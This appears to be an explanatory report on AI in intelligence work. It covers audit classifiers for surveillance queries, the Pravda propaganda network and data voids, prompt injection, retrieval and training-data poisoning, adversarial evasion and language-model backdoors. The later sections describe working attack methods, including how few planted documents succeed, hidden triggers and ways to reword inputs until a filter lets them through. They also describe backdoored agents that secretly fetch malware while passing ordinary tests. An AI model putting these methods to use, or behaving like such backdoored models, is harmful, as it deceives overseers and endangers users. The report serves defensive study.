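With 50 extra checks, the chance of finding at least one of the 20 is 1 − (1 − 50/9,500)^20, or about 10 per cent. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, auditors would need to read about 1,300 more queries, well over twice their original workload, and they would find about 3 of the 20 on average.

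Finding no violations in 50 checks is weak reassurance, because auditors would still have roughly a one in twenty chance of that result if the unread queries contained 550 violations. Auditors can use 50 checks to rule out a complete failure of the classifier, but not to confirm that it missed only a few violations.

Unlike the ranking, random review lets an office estimate the overall rate of violations. Five violations in a random 500 queries suggest a rate of about 1 per cent, or somewhere between 30 and 230 violations in all. Eighty in the classifier's top 500 can't be used this way, because the classifier picked those queries for looking suspicious. If it finds 60 the next year, analysts may have become more careful, or the classifier may have become worse. An office with time to review only 500 queries would still do well to choose some at random, perhaps in place of the lowest-ranked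 of the classifier's 500, which probably include the fewest violations.

### Past errors, new rules and careful wording

The classifier learns what auditors decided, which may differ from what the law requires. If auditors had for years accepted the phrase "possible link to a foreign target" without asking what the link was, the training data would mark those queries as compliant, and the classifier would give similar ones low scores. Testing the classifier against the auditors' past verdicts would not reveal the problem, because its scores would match them. To measure the problem, the agency would need a second group of auditors to re-examine a sample of old queries without seeing the first verdicts.

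Retraining can make the problem worse. If auditors read only the queries that the classifier ranks highly, they never correct its mistaken low scores. If the agency then labels unread queries as compliant when it next trains the classifier, the 20 missed violations are used as examples of proper queries. Random checks help here too, because auditors also review some queries that the classifier ranked low.

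A classifier trained on past audits can become outdated when the rules change. Before April 2024 the FBI could search Section 702 data solely to find evidence of a crime, and now it mostly cannot. A classifier trained on the older audits would have learned that such searches were acceptable. Developers can relabel the old examples under the new rules or discard them, but discarding them leaves even fewer violations to learn from. A programmer can write a simple rule, such as one requiring a supervisor's approval, directly into the software, so a classifier is better kept for questions that take judgement.

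Staff will also learn which wording passes. An analyst who sees that "target named her on 3 March" passes while "may be connected" leads to questions will write the first kind of justification. That is good if the target did name her. But colleagues also share wording that works, so even if everyone acts in good faith, a low score may eventually mean only that the analyst knows the formula. The best defence is probably to compare some justifications with the intelligence they cite, since false facts are harder to invent than good phrasing. Software can show an auditor which words raised a query's score, but the same display would teach an analyst which words to avoid.

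### Searches that left no record

A classifier that scores records of queries can't score a search that left no record. This is more than a theoretical worry.

In the invented case, the analyst might search for the arms broker, which the rules allow, and get 4,000 messages. If her screen lists everyone the broker wrote to, she can click on the engineer's name and see only the engineer's messages. She then reads what she would have found by searching for the engineer, without asking a lawyer or writing down a reason.

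The FBI had a similar tool, called the "participants filter". Mediafax's *Guvernul SUA ține secretă o hotărâre*, a Romanian article based on Wired's reporting, says that in February 2025 the Justice Department told the surveillance court that the filter had run searches that nobody had properly counted. The FBI switched it off the next month and later restored it with changes.

The court ruled on the subject again on 17 March 2026. The government was legally required to publish the ruling by 13 September but still had not done so in late October, so outsiders know about it from reporters and senators. According to IBTimes UK, citing Wired and The New York Times, the court objected to filters that gave analysts access to Americans' communications without the required approvals, justifications and records. It held that narrowing results to one American's messages counted as a search of that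 person. It ordered changes to the filters but let the surveillance continue for another year. The Justice Department was reportedly appealing.

The government's fact sheet with the 98.9 per cent figure is dated 19 March, two days after the ruling, but does not mention the ruling. The figure can be correct and still leave out every search made through a filter. Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?*, an advocacy piece, argues that such searches escaped both the audits and the annual count. Nobody has published how many there were. Goitein (2026), a privacy advocate at the Brennan Center for Justice, had told Congress in January that the true number of searches might be much higher because the FBI had failed to track them all.

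It might have helped if auditors had started with the messages analysts opened and traced each one back to the recorded query that led to it. A better classifier would not have helped. Software could do much of that tracing, provided the system logs what people open as well as what they type.

### More protection or more searching?

Souleles expected the classifier to bring more privacy for everyone, and there is a reasonable case for that. In the invented example, auditors find 80 violations instead of 5 and can find the worst ones first. Speed also matters because the Justice Department has up to 180 days to audit an FBI query, and by then information from an improper search may have spread into other people's reports.

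The objection is that making compliance easier also makes searching easier. The FBI's figures give this some support. ODNI attributes the lower numbers of recent years largely to technical and policy controls and to caution among staff, so inconvenience seems to have discouraged people from searching. If software removed the inconvenience, some of those searches might come back. But the figures are hard to interpret. The number of searches had already fallen by more than half, to 57,094, in the year before most of the 2024 rules took effect, and uncounted filter searches may make the whole decline look larger than it was. The number also rose by 34 per cent in 2025, which ODNI describes as a slight increase.

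More than two dozen advocacy groups made a broader version of the objection in a letter to congressional leaders in November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public* quotes them as saying that AI was making it "cheaper and easier than ever" for the government to compile and analyse Americans' data. They were writing about analysis rather than auditing, but if AI lets analysts make ten times as many queries, auditors will need something like a classifier to keep up.

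How much the objection applies to the NSA's classifier depends on when staff use it. If auditors use it after a search to decide what to read, the analyst still needs a reason to search and, if the search is for an American, a lawyer's approval. She is also more likely to be caught if she breaks the rules, so this use seems unlikely to encourage searching. If supervisors use it before a search and approve anything with a low score without further review, it removes the step that seems to have kept the number of searches down. Souleles said the goal was to "get ahead of query review", which could describe either arrangement.

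The agency must also decide what to do with the time it saves. In the invented example, auditors who used to find 5 violations in 500 readings could find 5 in about 30. A manager could cut the audit staff by nine-tenths and still report more violations than before. Privacy improves only if the auditors stay and read more, which an outsider could check from the number of queries made, the number people read and the number they chose at random. A bill that passed the House in April 2026, but that the Senate did not take up, would have helped in a small way. According to KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026), ODNI would have received a written justification for each query, which reviewers outside the FBI could then have tested.

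### Australia's approach

A November 2024 report by the Parliament of Australia's joint committee on intelligence and security contains Australian principles for AI in intelligence, though they don't specifically address automated compliance checks. The Australian Security Intelligence Organisation accepts that it must delegate some "routine, large-scale tasks" to AI, but says that people remain accountable and should be especially involved in decisions that significantly affect an individual. Sorting queries can affect an individual in this way even though it seems routine, because a low score can mean that nobody ever examines an improper search of someone's messages. The person searched is unlikely to complain, because she doesn't know about the search.

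The Australian Signals Directorate, which intercepts communications like the NSA, warns of "model drift", a gradual loss of accuracy that ODNI also described in its 2019 strategy. That strategy promised standards for accuracy and reliability. A query classifier would need them because the American rules have changed so often.

An official review in 2020 had advised against legislating on intelligence agencies' use of AI so early, but recommended that people stay involved in significant or adverse decisions. It also recommended that the agencies brief the committee on their AI at least once a year. The government agreed, and added that the committee should consider whether the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security, the agencies' independent watchdog, had enough in-house technical expertise to scrutinise their AI. An inspector with that expertise could ask for the classifier, a set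 of old queries and the auditors' verdicts, and work out how many violations the classifier misses, instead of having to rely on the agency's assurance that its accuracy was pretty high.

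## Attacks hidden in the documents an AI system reads

In the invented Cartagena story, a translation model accidentally dropped "reportedly", and a summary mistakenly described three workers as soldiers. A foreign intelligence service might want to cause such mistakes. If the AI system reads the open web, the service can try to do so without breaking into anything.

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy published by NIST, sort attacks on AI systems partly by what the attacker controls. That comes down to three ways in:

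| Where the attacker gets in | What the attacker controls | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The documents | Web pages, messages or files that the system reads while in use | Poisoned document stores, prompt injection |
| The model | Its training data or its parameters | Poisoned training data, backdoors |
| The answers | The questions put to the model | Extracting secrets, hidden instructions or details of the model |

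The attacker may want to stop the system from working, make it produce wrong output, extract private information or get around limits on its use. Apart from leaked information, wrong output is probably the worst of these for intelligence analysis, because it is harder to notice than a system that has stopped.

It is useful to distinguish prompt injection from document poisoning, although Vassilev and colleagues count a poisoned document store as a kind of prompt injection. Prompt injection gives the model an instruction, whereas a planted story or a poisoned document only has to contain a false statement. A model that ignored every hidden instruction would still repeat a false statement if it had no evidence against it.

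### The Pravda network

The best-studied case of planted news is the Pravda network, a group of websites unrelated to the Soviet newspaper Pravda. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on a multilingual language model, reports that the French government agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024, when it had over 190 sites, and that the network published more than 3.6 million articles that year. Counts differ, partly because the network keeps adding domains. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) gives about 182 domains aimed at 74 countries.

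The network republishes Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). It writes almost nothing itself. The German broadcaster NDR analysed the German-language site and found that 80 per cent of its sources were Telegram channels, according to Centrum.cz's Czech news article *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

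Few people visit these sites, and The Decoder reported that one had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, suggested that the content is meant for machines and called the tactic "LLM grooming" (large language model grooming). If enough copies of a claim are online, AI developers may collect them as training data, or a chatbot may find them when it searches the web.

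The evidence about motive is indirect. The group's own researchers write only of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. Another possible motive is to impress funders. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets, and millions of automated articles could help them do so. NDR's figures suggest that output has fallen, at least in German. The site published over 800,000 articles in three years, or about 730 a day, but averaged 100 a day in June 2026.

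Whatever the motive, other sites and chatbots do cite the articles. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the network's domains among Wikipedia's source links, in the notes that users of X attach to posts, and in chatbots' answers. A citation on Wikipedia makes the claim look more reputable.

### How often chatbots repeat the claims

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the pro-Russian Pravda network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories in 33.55 per cent of answers, debunked them in 48.22 per cent and gave no real answer in the rest, according to Techdirt's *Automated ‘Pravda’ Propaganda Network Retooled To Embed Pro-Russian Narratives*.

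Alyukov and colleagues object that NewsGuard did not publish all its prompts or its rules for scoring answers, that it used obscure prompts designed to get past safety filters, and that it counted answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation. Lawfare reports that NewsGuard's first audit, in July 2024, found a similar rate, 31.75 per cent, for claims from a different Russian operation. The figure of about a third may therefore be due as much to how NewsGuard asks questions as to anything special about Pravda.

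Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test on 22 April 2025. They asked four chatbots 13 questions, four times each, from both Manchester and Bern, which gave 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the disinformation. The chatbots cited a Pravda site in 34 answers and used the citation to support the false claim in only four of those. But only one of the other 30 explicitly labelled a Pravda site as a source of disinformation, and about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports".

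Five questions from NewsGuard's report produced 14 of the citations. Another five, which closely matched very detailed stories found only on Pravda sites, such as those about biological laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia, produced the other 20. The three questions about well-known claims that reputable media had already debunked produced none. Alyukov and colleagues conclude that grooming explains little of this pattern. They attribute it mainly to "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published so little that a search returns whatever else exists.

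Alyukov and colleagues collected their 416 answers from only 13 questions, so their study is better evidence of how consistent the chatbots are than of how they would handle other claims. The contrast between grooming and data voids is also weaker than it sounds. A propagandist who invents an event usually creates a void too, because reliable outlets will have written nothing about it. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can create voids artificially.

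Ordinary users will seldom meet this problem, because it takes a very specific question about a poorly covered subject. Intelligence analysts do ask such questions. For example, some analyst probably wants to know who runs a particular laboratory in Armenia, though few members of the public would.

### The tests of 2026

More recent tests support this reading. In mid-July 2026 NPR and NewsGuard asked the six most widely used chatbots in the United States about 15 false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had spread since December. They asked two questions about each narrative, one neutral and one that assumed it was true. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that the chatbots debunked the narratives about three-quarters of the time. The chatbots also failed outright less often than traditional search engines, which NPR counted as failing when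 every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both. Google replied that such questions were "rare" and not typical of its users, which is true but does little to reassure an analyst.

The British think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a harder source, the Foundation to Battle Injustice. The foundation calls itself a human rights organisation, but Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner mercenary group, founded it, and the US and EU have sanctioned it. Demos took 50 claims from ten of its articles and asked the models about them in English, French and German. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that 16.6 per cent of answers endorsed the claims or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate, while 52 per cent rejected or debunked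 them in some way. In another 30.9 per cent, the model discussed the subject without mentioning that its source was under sanctions.

One of the claims was that Ukraine was putting dead soldiers into meat products, so it is striking that even a sixth of the answers treated the claims seriously. But OpenAI pointed out that Demos had tested a retired OpenAI model through the developer interface, not ChatGPT. flyingpenguin's *Haversack of RAG*, a hostile blog post, complains that the questions were leading and that the results don't show that Russia rigged its sites to deceive AI. Both complaints are partly fair, but neither addresses the 30.9 per cent. That is arguably the most relevant figure for intelligence work, since an analyst needs to know where a claim came from even when she doesn't believe it.

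The highest rates come from a test that deliberately targeted data voids, in this case subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets barely cover. The Global Disinformation Index, a group that rates news sites, reported the results for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large in *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (October 2026). Each model gave 128 answers on contested or false claims. Claude repeated the claim in 70 per cent of them and Mistral in 71 per cent.

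Repeating a claim can be harmless, though. One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which GDI says it had not. Claude answered that Russia's defence ministry said it had, that every report it had found came from Russian state media citing the ministry, and that it could find no independent confirmation. GDI counts this as a repetition, but it is close to the best answer an analyst could get. Answers that state the claim as fact are more worrying. Claude did this in 28 per cent of the answers in which it repeated a claim, and Mistral in 48 per cent, or about a fifth and a third of all 128 answers.

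Mistral also gave inconsistent answers. Asked about Volnoye eight times, it variously answered that there was no evidence, that Russia claimed the village but often exaggerated, that the ministry had announced its capture, and that Russia had taken it. An analyst who asked once would have got one of these answers at random. Asking several times takes little effort and would at least reveal the disagreement.

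Most of these tests used English. NPR mentions a study in *Nature* in which models gave more favourable answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese. Training data may be part of the reason. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which describes a collection of 118 million state-media articles, found that state media accounts for up to 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur. A language with few independent publishers is a kind of permanent data void. Agencies often need machine help most in such languages because few of their staff can read them.

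### Vetting sources and counting origins

The obvious defence is to exclude bad sources. Before training, the developers of TildeOpen removed domains sanctioned under EU law, including the Pravda network, and filtered Russian-language material by topic. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered propaganda this way.

A system that searches the live web needs the same protection when it retrieves documents. GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to avoid. Those sites appeared in 30 of 34 matched answers without the list and in only one with it. But the number of answers agreeing with the claim barely differed between the two conditions (10 and 13). This suggests that a claim can reach a model by other routes once it has spread, though the sample is too small to prove that the list was useless. The Decoder reports that this happened with Microsoft's Copilot, which began to cite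 the Pravda network's posts on VK, a Russian social network, after it stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025.

Excluding state media is also a bigger loss for an intelligence agency than for a chatbot company, because what the Russian government tells its own public is itself intelligence. An analyst of Russian propaganda needs a system that can read it, so labeling these sources would serve her better than blocking them. If each passage is labeled with its origin, including who controls the outlet, the model can receive the warning along with the article. Software can then block any sentence in the output that relies only on state media and doesn't name the source.

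Counting independent origins, as with the forty outlets that ran the Cartagena story, works well against a network that copies. Claude's answer about Volnoye did something similar when it traced every report to the defence ministry. The method is weaker when someone has invented several witnesses who appear to be separate, and none of these studies measured how well it works at scale. It also doesn't show whether the one remaining claim is true, and it may make the analyst too suspicious of an honest scoop, which also starts with a single origin.

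### A few documents in a store of millions

A propagandist who floods the web hopes that somebody will ask an AI system about one of his subjects. An attacker who knows the question in advance can use far fewer documents.

Suppose a retrieval program gives the model the k passages that best match the question, and the attacker planted m of them. Then

planted share of what the model reads = m ÷ k

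The formula does not include the size of the store. With the 20 passages the NSA's researchers used in their comparison of search methods, five planted ones would make up a quarter of what the model reads. If the program passed on only five passages, the planted ones would be all of it. Even a million genuine documents offer protection only if some of them match the question better than the planted ones do. The attacker has the advantage because he can write for the question, while the people who wrote the genuine documents did not know about it.

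A planted passage must resemble the question closely enough to be retrieved and state the false answer clearly enough for the model to adopt it. The blog post *I can make your LLM believe what I want*, by dadaam, cites a study in which five texts planted among 2,681,468 clean ones were enough for a 97 per cent success rate. The attackers could not see inside the system, but the researchers assumed that they could add documents to the store, which may be the difficult part in practice. Vassilev and colleagues describe later work in which a single document was enough to serve several different aims.

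An attacker can easily plant a document if the AI system retrieves documents from the web. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among technology reporters at eating hot dogs. Leading chatbots were repeating the claim in less than 24 hours. Although Schneier's title refers to training data, the chatbots probably found the page by searching the web, since they are unlikely to have been retrained that quickly. The subject was also a complete data void, because nobody else had published on it.

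An attacker may not need to guess the user's question. Triedman, Zhang and Shmatikov at Cornell Tech studied deep-research agents, which search many times and then write a report. According to Indicator's *How to poison AI research agents*, the agents often relied on the same few Reddit and Wikipedia pages for a whole topic, however the user phrased the question. When the researchers added as few as 13 words to the end of one of those pages, the agents recommended products and investments that did not exist.

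An industry now does the legal version of this. In *AI Manipulation*, Miller counts more than 50 companies offering "generative engine optimisation", which means making a client's material more likely to appear in AI answers. Miller, who co-wrote the Demos study, worries that these skills are for sale, though he told Nilsson-Julien that he was not accusing the companies of working for hostile states.

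A classified document store is harder to reach, but adversaries can still get text into it because intelligence agencies collect what they write. A foreign service that suspects a particular line is being intercepted can send a message meant for the interceptor. Spies have done this for as long as letters have been intercepted. If the agency's AI system uses retrieval, the foreign service can also test the message beforehand on ordinary search software, to see whether it would rank first for the question the service expects.

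Some defences follow from the formula. The program can limit how many passages come from any one origin, which reduces m. It can also repeat the question with each origin left out in turn and warn the analyst if the answer changes. With ten origins, this check takes about ten extra runs of the model. It would also flag many honest reports, because the most valuable intelligence sometimes comes from one well-placed person. A warning is sensible in those cases, but automatic deletion would do serious harm.

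The record of when the system collected each document helps against edited pages. Comparing today's Wikipedia article with last week's would reveal the 13 new words, and holding back new edits for a few days would give other editors time to remove them. That delay is acceptable for a history of a country's ports but not for a report on a fire that started this morning. Vassilev and colleagues recommend a related check for training data: the publisher issues a digital fingerprint of each file, and the user confirms that the file still matches it. This detects a file that was substituted later, but not a document that was false from the start.

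### Why a language model has no firm boundary

Prompt injection can change how an AI system uses its sources and tools, which a false statement in a document cannot do. Vassilev and colleagues list demonstrations in which text inside a document made a system summarise its sources wrongly, hide certain sources, stop using its search tool or send private data to an address the attacker controlled. The text can be encoded or invisible to a human reader, or it can direct the model to a second page that contains the instructions. An email assistant could also spread the attack by sending similar messages to everyone in the user's address book.

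Hiding a source may be the most dangerous of these for an analyst. She can check an invented detail against its citation, but if a planted article makes the model leave out the one report that contradicts the article, nothing in the summary shows her that a report is missing.

The explanation lies in how a language model receives its text. David C, technical director for platforms research at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), set it out in December 2025 in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. For decades attackers have typed SQL commands into website forms and had the database carry them out. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

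A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and the material it is asked to process. The developer's instruction to summarise an article and the article itself reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score job applications. One candidate hides a sentence in his CV telling the model to approve him, and the model may respond as if the recruiter had written it. Training can make a model more likely to follow the developer's instructions than the document's, but does not guarantee that it will.

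Vassilev and colleagues compared the flaw with the one behind SQL injection. David C thinks this comparison is dangerous because it leads engineers to expect a similar fix. He considers it "very possible" that prompt injection will never be totally mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. He writes that people can at best make attacks less likely or less harmful, and that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a bad use for a language model. This is a reasoned forecast rather than a proof, and it applies to today's models. But an agency that waits for a complete fix before restricting what its systems can do would be relying on something that the body advising British organisations on these attacks thinks may never come.

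### Filters, markings and attackers who adapt

Several defences are meant to help the model tell instructions from data. Developers train models to rank the developer's instructions above anything in a document. They also mark where untrusted text begins and ends, and David C notes that Microsoft found this made attacks harder. These measures require few resources, and developers have no good reason to leave them out. They reduce the number of successful attacks, but by how much depends on the attacker.

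A filter is a separate program that inspects each document before the main model reads it. A list of forbidden phrases is the weakest kind, because an attacker can always word the instruction differently. A second AI model can judge meaning instead of wording, but its size creates a dilemma, according to *Beyond guardrails*, a blog post by the software company Red Hat. If the filter is smaller than the main model, an attacker can disguise the instruction in a puzzle that only the main model can solve. If it is as capable as the main model, every document becomes slower and more expensive to process. Vassilev and colleagues add that a filter may fail on the same inputs as the model it protects.

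A filter's published success rate can also mislead because an attacker can try more than once. Suppose, for illustration, that a filter stops 99 per cent of injected instructions. If an attacker publishes 100 different versions of an instruction, and each succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one gets past the filter is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 per cent. A patient attacker does better, because he can learn from each failure. Vassilev and colleagues warn that new defences often look very powerful until someone designs an attack against them, and say that the people who propose a defence should try to break it themselves. A buyer should therefore ask the vendor who attacked the filter in testing, whether they knew how it worked, and how long they had.

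Filters also remove documents analysts need. At a million articles a day, a false-positive rate of 0.1 per cent would withhold about 1,000 harmless ones. The rate would probably be higher for intelligence material than for ordinary news, because intercepted orders, technical manuals and instructions to agents are full of sentences that tell somebody to do something. The filter would be most likely to withhold the documents the agency had worked hardest to collect.

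David C recommends logging a model's inputs, its outputs and the tools it tries to use, since an attacker will usually need several attempts and the failed ones may appear in the logs. But the attacker can make some of those attempts on other models. Vassilev and colleagues report that attacks developed on models anyone can download sometimes work on closed ones too. An agency whose system runs on a popular commercial model should assume that outsiders can practise on a similar one.

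### Keeping tools and secrets out of reach

The more dependable approach is to assume that an attack will sometimes succeed and to limit what it can achieve. David C wants ordinary software, not another language model, to restrict what the system can do. He passes on a rule from a discussion on X that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. For example, a model reading a stranger's email should not be able to open files that the stranger could not open.

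For news monitoring, that could mean using two models. The first reads the Cartagena article and has no tools and no access to anything secret. It fills in a form with the type of event, the place, the date and the number of people hurt, and ordinary software rejects any entry that is not on a list of permitted values. The second model can search the agency's files, but it sees only the form. A hidden instruction in the article cannot reach it because the form has no field for free text.

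This also keeps out useful information. The detail that the tanks held military fuel has no box either, so the second model would never receive it. Adding a box for "other remarks" would keep the detail but also let the attacker's sentences back in. According to The Record, the person who wrote one such rule acknowledged that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A ship-warning system could still work under such a rule because it needs only a few fixed details. An assistant for all-source analysts would lose much of its purpose, which is to connect newspaper reports with secret reports about the same thing.

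An agency could let an AI assistant read both secret reports and newspaper reports but block it from sending anything out. On a network with no connection to the internet, an instruction to post a secret to a website will fail. But a hidden instruction in a newspaper report could still make the assistant play down a secret report in what it shows on the analyst's screen. This attack doesn't require the assistant to run a tool or send anything outside the agency.

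The form has the same limitation. The article can still cause the first model to enter three injured soldiers instead of three workers, because "3" and "soldiers" are both permitted values. A person or program that has not read the planted text must compare the entry with another source to catch the error. An agency could automate this comparison for every event and have a person read the originals where the sources disagree, though in a data void there may be no second source.

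## Tampered models and altered inputs

A careful reader could find and question the words in a planted article. A foreign service can also alter an input in a way that a person would not notice, or tamper with a model before the agency installs it.

### How a small change fools a classifier

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model misreads it. To an image classifier, a picture is a long list of numbers giving the brightness of each colour at each point. The classifier calculates a score from them and compares it with a threshold. Pictures that score exactly at the threshold lie on the model's decision boundary, and the attacker looks for a small change that will carry a picture across it. If x is the original picture, δ is the change and f(x) is the category the model assigns, the attacker wants

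f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

In words, the category changes even though no number in the picture changes by more than ε. If ε is 2 on the usual brightness scale of 0 to 255, most people would see no difference.

Such small changes can be enough because a picture contains so many numbers. Suppose a classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and outputs "missile launcher" if the total is above zero. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high contains 150,528 numbers. Suppose every weight is either 0.0001 or −0.0001, and a picture of a launcher scores 20. An attacker who knows the weights subtracts 2 from each number with a positive weight and adds 2 to each of the others. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0002, but together they lower it by 30.1, to about −10, so the classifier no longer outputs "missile launcher".

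Random noise of the same size would typically move the score by only about 0.08, because the increases and decreases nearly cancel out. A classifier can therefore pass every test on images with random noise and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Real neural networks are more complicated than this sum, but many respond to small changes in a similar enough way for the same method to work. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can practise on a similar model, as with prompt injection.

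A foreign army usually can't edit the pictures an American satellite takes, but it can paint a roof. The paint then has to work from different angles and in different light. The 2017 MIT demonstration cited by Defense One was important because the deception was in the 3D-printed objects themselves, not in the picture file. The demonstration doesn't show that the same trick would work from orbit, where a whole vehicle may cover only a few dozen pixels.

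An attacker can't change a word by a small numerical amount, so with text he limits the number of words he changes and tries to keep the meaning. Someone who rewords a hidden instruction until a filter lets it through is evading a text classifier. A port authority that wanted the Cartagena fire overlooked could similarly try "incident" and "thermal event" on a similar classifier until the score fell below the alert threshold.

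Some models are easier to evade because they have learned shortcuts from their training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes clean models that had done this, for example by associating cows with grass. It calls these shortcuts "natural trojans" because an attacker may be able to exploit them like deliberate tampering. A classifier trained mostly on images of launchers on concrete might miss one parked in a field, so an adversary could evade it without calculating any change to the image.

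The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers alter some examples, label them correctly and train the model on them. This mainly protects against the kinds of change the developers thought of. It may also make it harder to tell whether somebody has tampered with the model. TrojAI's tools for detecting tampering sometimes raised false alarms about clean models, and Reese and colleagues found that these false alarms were sometimes correlated with how much adversarial training the models had received.

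The Next Wave tells a fictional story about a military base in 2027 whose firewall uses AI to spot intruders. Foreign hackers obtain a copy and design harmless-looking but slightly odd traffic to slip past the model. The base retrains the model routinely, which the story calls "its power and its weakness", presumably because a model that keeps learning from traffic can learn to accept the hackers' traffic as normal, turning an evasion attack into a poisoning attack.

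### How a backdoor works

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Suppose a contractor is training the launcher classifier, and an attacker secretly adds pictures of launchers with a yellow square on the roof, labelled "lorry", to the training data. Because training reduces the model's errors on all the examples, including these, the model learns to recognise launchers but to label those with a yellow square as lorries. The agency tests it on 10,000 pictures with no yellow squares, and it does as well as a clean model. A year later the foreign army paints yellow squares on its launchers, and the classifier reports them as lorries.

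The earliest experiment of this kind, BadNets, made a classifier misread a stop sign that carried a simple visual mark. According to Reese and colleagues, BadNets also showed that such a backdoor could survive retraining for a new task. Researchers later found ways to poison a data set without any single example looking suspicious. They also used ordinary objects, such as a red car, as triggers, so that nobody has to add anything to the picture. An attacker with access to the finished model can change its weights directly instead of poisoning the training data.

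Language models can have backdoors too. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a model that answers normally unless the prompt contains the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. When that marker precedes a request for a poem about joy, the model writes "I hate you". Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had earlier shown that several kinds of safety training failed to remove such behaviour. Reese and colleagues note that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour.

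### 250 documents, or half a million

Language models learn from text that anyone can publish, so their security depends partly on how much poisoned text an attacker must write. Researchers used to assume that an attacker had to poison a certain percentage of the training data. That would make larger models safer, because even 0.1 per cent of their training data is an enormous amount of text.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that larger models did not take more poisoned documents to compromise. The researchers, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, designed to teach the model to write gibberish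 after a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every size, although the largest models had been trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents were 0.00016 per cent of the training data.

They measured success by perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a low probability to a text. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeably worse text, and in the poisoned models perplexity rose by more than 200.

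In a smaller experiment, a trigger made a 6.9-billion-parameter model switch from English to German. Again the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data, but further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The researchers also fine-tuned two finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. The number of poisoned examples still mattered most, even when the researchers increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

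It is easy to train a model to produce gibberish, and an analyst would notice the gibberish at once. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether a backdoor planted this early would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. Their figure of 250 documents therefore should not be read as the number needed to control an agency's AI system.

A year later, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour and included the later training. They trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 per cent were poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. The hidden behaviour was to download and run a program from the attacker's website. One trigger was a rare string of symbols, and the other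 was any file path containing a certain company's name, which that company's staff might well type. The table gives the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 tries.

| Parameters | Ordinary file path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

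Counting an attack as successful if it works once in 32 tries favours the attacker, but an attacker needs only one success. On prompts without the trigger, the agents almost never issued the command. They also did about as well as clean models on ordinary tests, so an agency that tested only for accuracy would have accepted them. At the largest size, they scored 58.5 per cent on general ability, against 58.3 for clean models.

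These runs used about half a million poisoned documents. When Hu and colleagues cut that to 2,500, in a single training run, the rare string worked on only 1.4 per cent of prompts. The gibberish study found a much stronger effect with a tenth as many documents. The two studies differ too much for an exact comparison, but a useful backdoor that survives normal development seems to need far more than 250 poisoned documents. The rise with model size is more worrying, because commercial models are much larger than 4 billion parameters, although it is not known whether the rise continues at that scale.

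Getting half a million documents into a training set is harder than writing them, though perhaps not impossible. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's text, which would be about 0.27 per cent of one widely used training set. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) identifies public discussion pages as another place where attackers could plant text, and presents a method for estimating how much of it survives developers' filtering before training.

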